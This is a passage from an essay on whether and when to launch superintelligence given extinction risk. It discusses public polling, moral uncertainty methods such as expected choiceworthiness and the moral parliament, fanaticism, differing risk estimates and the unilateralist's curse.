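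Neither the AP-NORC question nor the Quinnipiac one is about the trade itself. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast because of lost jobs might still accept a small risk of extinction for a cure for ageing. Others might want to go ahead despite being very worried about human survival, just as patients often fear operations they have agreed to. A poll about the trade would have to give a probability of extinction, what people would gain if all went well, and what would happen if nobody took the risk. The wording would matter a great deal. Roser notes that 37 percent of people in a recent Pew survey chose a middle answer when one was offered.

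American polls also don't represent everyone who would bear the risk. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). A world vote of the kind Häggström wants could therefore produce either result.

Public Citizen and other opponents instead sued in November 2026 to halt work on new models. If they win, the work will stop without a vote, but the judges will have decided whether the companies broke the law, not whether the public accepts the risk.

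### Choosing without knowing which value function is right

Voters, developers and governments may also be unsure how bad extinction is. *Moral uncertainty and public justification* distinguishes this uncertainty from disagreement with other people, and notes that philosophers have developed separate research programmes for the two.

Suppose someone is 80 percent confident in a person-affecting view that counts only years of life for people now alive, and 20 percent confident in the total view. Launching superintelligence would carry a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, and success would give each person now alive 1,400 years instead of 40. If humanity survives, 10¹⁶ further people will each live for a century whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. Their lives would total about 122 million years for each person now alive.

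| View | Never build | Build at 10% risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting | 40 | 1,260 | +1,220 |
| Total | 122 million | 110 million | −12.2 million |

*Expected years of life, per person now alive*

The simplest rule is to follow the theory we find most likely, which here means building. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe a serious flaw in this rule. Suppose someone has 9 percent confidence in each of ten versions of utilitarianism and 10 percent in egoism. Under this rule they have to follow egoism, because it is the single most likely theory, even though they are 90 percent sure that doing so is wrong.

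Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids this by treating moral theories as expected value treats outcomes. Each theory gives every option a score, its choiceworthiness, for how strongly the theory supports choosing it. We multiply each score by our confidence in the theory, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend this approach at book length. In the example, the difference between building and never building is

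0.8 × 1,220 + 0.2 × (−12.2 million) ≈ −2.4 million,

so we shouldn't build. Building would win only if our confidence in the total view were below about 1 in 10,000.

Bostrom suggested a third method, the moral parliament, in 2006. Each moral theory sends delegates to an imagined parliament in proportion to our confidence in it, and the delegates bargain and then vote. Newberry and Ord favour a vote in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, which stops the majority from ignoring everyone else. If the delegates in the example don't reach a deal, the vote has an 80 percent chance of choosing to build now and a 20 percent chance of choosing never to build. This lottery gives people now alive an average of 1,016 years and carries an 8 percent risk of extinction.

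Suppose the launch risk falls by a tenth each year. With the death rates in Bostrom's timing model, building in ten years would give people an average of about 1,060 years at a risk of about 3.5 percent. Both groups of delegates should prefer this to the lottery. So the same moral beliefs would lead a person to build now, in ten years or never, depending on how they handle their uncertainty.

### Why the total view tends to win

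Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that the total view prevails in the example for a general reason. In one of their cases, an act makes present people slightly better off but might cause extinction. The total view's case against the act grows without limit as the number of possible future people increases. The person-affecting case for the act stays the same, because present people gain just as much however many others might follow. So if we have any confidence in the total view and we maximise expected choiceworthiness, the total view will determine our choice once the possible future population is large enough.

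Their worked example is fairly conservative. It assumes that humanity can expect another million years, with seven billion people born each century, and that the present generation can lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1 percent of their lifetime well-being. The lower risk adds 700 million future lives in expectation, while the sacrifice is equivalent to losing seven million lives. Once the sacrifice is subtracted, the total view favours safety 99 times as strongly as the person-affecting view favours risk. Confidence of about 1 percent in the total view is then enough to make safety the better choice.

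Superintelligence offers present people a gain of much more than 0.1 percent of their well-being, so it takes more confidence in the total view to outweigh that gain. If we assume Greaves and Ord's million-year future, as in the earlier example, building superintelligence at a 10 percent risk is better unless our confidence in the total view is above about 1.4 percent. If humanity would last only another four centuries at its present size, building would be better even on the total view.

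The total view can also outweigh other views in favour of taking a risk. In another of Greaves and Ord's cases, people accept a 10 percent lower quality of life for a century so that humanity can settle 100,000 planets. The total view supports settlement 100 million times as strongly as the person-affecting view opposes it. If building superintelligence now were the only way to settle other planets, similar reasoning would support launching it even if doing so were very dangerous.

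Other theories can also come close to the total view. Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that the average view converges with a critical-level view when our choice leaves enough people unaffected. But averaging over different critical levels could count against survival. Mogensen finds this somewhat disturbing, because most lives may fall well below a positive critical level set in the most plausible way.

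### Can we compare value across theories?

Greaves and Ord's result requires a common scale for the values that different moral theories assign. To show why this is difficult, they compare 4 people at a well-being of 50 with 16 people at 25. The average view prefers the first population by 25 units and the total view prefers the second by 200, so the second has the higher expected value if we are equally confident in both views. But we could multiply all the average view's numbers by a million without changing any of its recommendations, and then the first would have the higher expected value. Some philosophers conclude that comparisons of value between theories are meaningless.

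The person-affecting and total views are easier to compare than most. Both can assign the same value to a year of life for someone now alive and differ only on whether other people count, and the table above relies on this shared value. Other philosophers would rescale the theories to give them equal weight, for instance by giving their values the same variance. Mogensen points out that if we do this afresh for each choice between two options, the stakes are the same under every theory. We would then always follow the theory we have more confidence in, which in the example means building. MacAskill and colleagues recommend this kind of rescaling only for theories that don't already have a common scale, so the dispute is over whether agreement about the value of present people's lives is enough to provide one. It seems enough to me for a view that simply leaves future people out of the total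 view's sum, but most person-affecting views are more complicated.

Greaves and Ord set aside theories on which some outcomes can't be compared, although many defenders of neutrality hold such a theory. Including them may create further problems. Newberry and Ord note that, on one way of combining theories, the slightest confidence in a theory with widespread incomparability makes all our options incomparable.

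### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Newberry and Ord also worry that a moral theory can determine our decisions even when we hardly believe it, if it puts enough at stake. For example, a theory on which killing any insect is as bad as killing a person could end up determining how we live. This is a form of fanaticism, in which tiny probabilities of enormous value outweigh every other consideration.

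Greaves and Ord discuss Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any reward you like in return. You don't believe him, but if there is any chance that he is telling the truth, a large enough reward gives handing over the wallet the higher expected value. Greaves and Ord think their own result is more like buying home insurance, which is sensible even if the chance of a claim is under 1 percent. Their reason is that an honest enquirer should probably give the total view a probability of at least 1 percent. This is a fair defence of giving the total view some weight, but it doesn't help when the probability of the outcome itself is minute.

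*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024), by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, shows how hard it is to avoid fanaticism. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent. Each later ticket gives ten times as many years as the one before and is only 0.1 percent less likely to work. Each exchange looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living past the night.

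Every theory of how to value gambles therefore has at least one of three unwelcome features. It may be reckless, so that the whole series of exchanges is worth making. It may be timid, so that at some point a tiny extra risk is not worth taking for any gain, however large. Or it may allow one gamble to be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

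Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that we should accept recklessness because the alternatives are worse. If we reject it, our choices may have to depend on events that we can't affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt. We may also have to prefer one option even though we know that we would prefer the other whatever we learned about those events. These are serious problems, but many people would rather accept them than give their wallet to a mugger who promises an enormous reward and will almost certainly not deliver it.

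Fanaticism is a problem for the case for caution, which often relies on astronomical numbers. By the figures in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, 10³⁸ people could live in the Virgo Supercluster in a single century. A 10⁻³⁰ chance of losing that century would be at least as bad in expectation as 100 million deaths, which would rule out almost any ordinary action, even crossing a street. But supporters of haste can use the same numbers, by pointing to a 10⁻³⁰ chance that a short pause turns into a permanent ban and humanity never leaves Earth. The result then depends on which of the two tiny probabilities is larger, which nobody can tell.

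The case for haste can become fanatical even if it ignores future generations. If success would give people a billion years of life and only length of life matters, a 1-in-25-million chance of success is as good as 40 certain years. Discounting prevents this. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, even endless life could never justify a risk above about 45 percent. But discounting leads to timidity, since someone who was sure of 1,400 years would turn down a 97 percent chance of living forever. Giving lexical priority to avoiding extinction is also timid, because it rejects any benefit, however large, to avoid the smallest increase in risk.

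Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths, but he won't declare such a risk forbidden on that basis alone. He also now considers arguments about distant generations an impractical detour. He puts the present danger from AI at well above 10 percent, and at that level the case for caution doesn't depend on tiny probabilities.

### One percent, ten percent or fifty

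Other people's estimates of the danger are very different. Häggström reports that Amodei, who runs one of the companies taking the risk, put it at 10 to 25 percent in 2023, while Yudkowsky and Soares consider disaster nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept from continued AI development. He gave his own as 2 percent because he thought the hope that AI would save us from other dangers justified that much risk.

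This table compares Aaronson's limit with some break-even risks calculated earlier. The second row adds a value of 1,400 years per living person for humanity's survival. The last row uses the total view from the example above, in which humanity's future is equally long on both paths.

| What the calculation counts | Highest acceptable risk | Risk is 1% | Risk is 10% | Risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
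| Years of life for people now alive | 97% | Build | Build | Build |
| The same, plus humanity's survival | 49% | Build | Build | Don't build |
| Growth and halved mortality (Jones, curvature 2) | 29% | Build | Build | Don't build |
| Growth alone (Jones, curvature 2) | 4.9% | Build | Don't build | Don't build |
| Aaronson's own judgement | 2% | Build | Don't build | Don't build |
| All future lives | 0.001% | Don't build | Don't build | Don't build |

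In the first and last rows, the value function determines the conclusion despite the dispute about probability. In the other four, people who share a value function can still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how likely the danger is.

Someone who isn't sure whom to believe can average the estimates. If they are 90 percent confident that the risk is 1 percent and 10 percent confident that it is 50 percent, their overall estimate is 5.9 percent. That is enough to reverse the verdict on growth alone, even though they think the optimists are probably right.

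When people can wait for safety to improve, a higher estimate of the risk makes the best wait longer. Suppose again that the risk falls by a tenth each year. In Binder's model of humanity's survival, with a 0.1 percent annual risk from other causes, the best wait is almost nothing if the risk today is 1 percent, 23 years if it is 10 percent and 39 years if it is 50 percent.

Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a system. An expected-value calculation has no such burden of proof, since it uses whatever estimate we have. But the requirement makes more sense when the people who make the estimate also profit from the launch. It would also help with repeated risks. Häggström warns against accepting a new 2 percent risk of extinction for each model from each company, since after 35 such releases humanity would more likely be extinct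 than alive.

Competition adds a further problem, because the most optimistic company can make the decision for everybody, even if every company calculates correctly from its own estimate. Suppose five companies could each launch a superintelligence, and each would do so if it thought the risk was below 5 percent. If their estimates are 2, 8, 10, 15 and 40 percent, four believe that launching would be a mistake, but the company with the 2 percent estimate launches anyway. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.
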